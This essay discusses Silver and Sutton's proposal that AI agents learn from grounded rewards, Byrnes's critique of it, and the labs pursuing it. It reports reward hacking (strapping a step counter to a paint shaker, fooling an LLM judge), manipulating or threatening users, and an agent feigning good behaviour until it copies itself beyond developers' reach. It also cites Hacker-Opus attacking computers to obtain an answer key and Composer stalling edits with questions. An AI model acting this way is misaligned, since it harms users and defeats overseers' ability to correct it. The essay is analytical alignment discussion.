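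Silver and Sutton illustrate the difference with the history of physics. An agent trained only on human ideas from 1,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained on ideas from 300 years ago would use Newton's laws. People moved beyond each view by doing experiments. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that a language model could move beyond existing ideas by experiment.

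Sutton made this distinction before the results of 2026, so he didn't invent it to explain them away. But it weakens his own best example. The rules of Go are known too, and Sutton puts AlphaGo in the same category as mathematics. If we can infer little about the physical world from success with known rules, then AlphaZero's victories are weak evidence that an agent could learn about that world without human knowledge.

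Tasks with unknown rules would be a better test. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules of small games by acting. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score is some evidence that a language model can do this. But those games are tiny compared with a workplace or a laboratory, and the model doesn't have to remember them for months.

### Rewards taken from the world

An agent that learns mainly from experience needs a reward that doesn't depend on someone grading each action in advance. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of what the agent did. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it tasted good, whereas an expert who scores the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the result. An agent trained on the expert's scores couldn't learn that an odd-looking recipe works if the expert always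 rejected it.

Exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels could all serve as grounded rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose the goal through a second network that combines such signals into one reward. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the network might combine sleep and step counts. The user's satisfaction would then be used to adjust the combination.

Suppose the reward is half the number of steps, in thousands, plus half the hours of sleep. A day with 20,000 steps and five hours of sleep scores 12.5, while one with 10,000 steps and eight hours scores 9. The agent therefore pushes the user to walk more and sleep less. When the user complains of being tired, the second network changes the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. The first day now scores 8 and the second 8.4, so the agent encourages more sleep.

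Silver and Sutton think a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. If an agent were told to make paperclips, for example, people could correct its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee perfect alignment between what an AI pursues and what people intend.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents but argues that this plan would fail. For example, the agent could fasten the step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter registered 100,000 steps while the user slept for five hours, the score would be 52.5 with the first set of weights and 24 with the second, far more than on any day without tampering. Making the user's satisfaction part of the reward would only give the agent another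 signal to manipulate, for instance by threatening the user. If every available combination of signals rewards bad behaviour, choosing between them cleverly doesn't help.

Developers usually correct such problems by watching how an agent behaves and then changing its reward. Cursor did this when Composer began asking questions to avoid risky edits. Byrnes expects this approach to work for some time, then fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. Such an agent could behave well until it had copied itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach, and by then it would be too late to correct it. A reward that covered only the next hour would make this less likely, but it would also prevent the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

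*Foom & Doom 2*, a follow-up by Byrnes, says the problem is serious partly because programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. Developers can now express what they want more easily by having a language model judge behaviour against written principles. But the judge can also be fooled, and Byrnes argues that adding a learned component to the reward only changes the form of the cheating.

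Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate those users, and Hacker-Opus attacked other computers to get an answer key. Byrnes's prediction that a powerful agent would be indifferent to whether people live or die goes well beyond these cases. It depends on the agent being far more capable than today's and on nearly all its behaviour coming from rewards. In replies to comments on the post, Byrnes says the second condition doesn't hold for current language models, which get most of their tendencies from pretraining.

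Silver and Sutton regard human text as a limit on what an agent can achieve, while Byrnes sees it as one reason to take a chatbot's apparent kindness at face value, since the model learned from people who are mostly kind. Silver and Sutton themselves say that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret, and that agents with long-term goals will give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

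They also expect physical experiments to slow any rapid self-improvement, because a drug trial takes time however clever the agent is. This expectation is reasonable for medicine, but much less so for mathematics and software, where a program can check an attempt in seconds or minutes.

### The companies betting on experience

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, when Sutton left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's company. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that they want an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Their target is a network with a trillion weights. Javed says just storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts today, but he thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

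Oak Lab is starting with a small team. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the team has a vision and "inklings" of how to carry out the steps. Javed expects the new methods to do worse than current ones before they do better, and says that large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept this. He may be right, but then outsiders could learn little from poor early results about whether the approach will work.

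Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed investment. Three of the six new cofounders worked on AlphaStar with Silver. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes an agreement with Google Cloud for the chips the company will use to build what it calls "superlearners". Neither article describes any results.

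Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are instead adding more and more reinforcement learning to language models, and this approach has produced the proofs and the working agents so far. It has also had several more years and much more money, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better in the long run. Patel thinks both sides could be right, because if language models reach general intelligence first, the systems they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.
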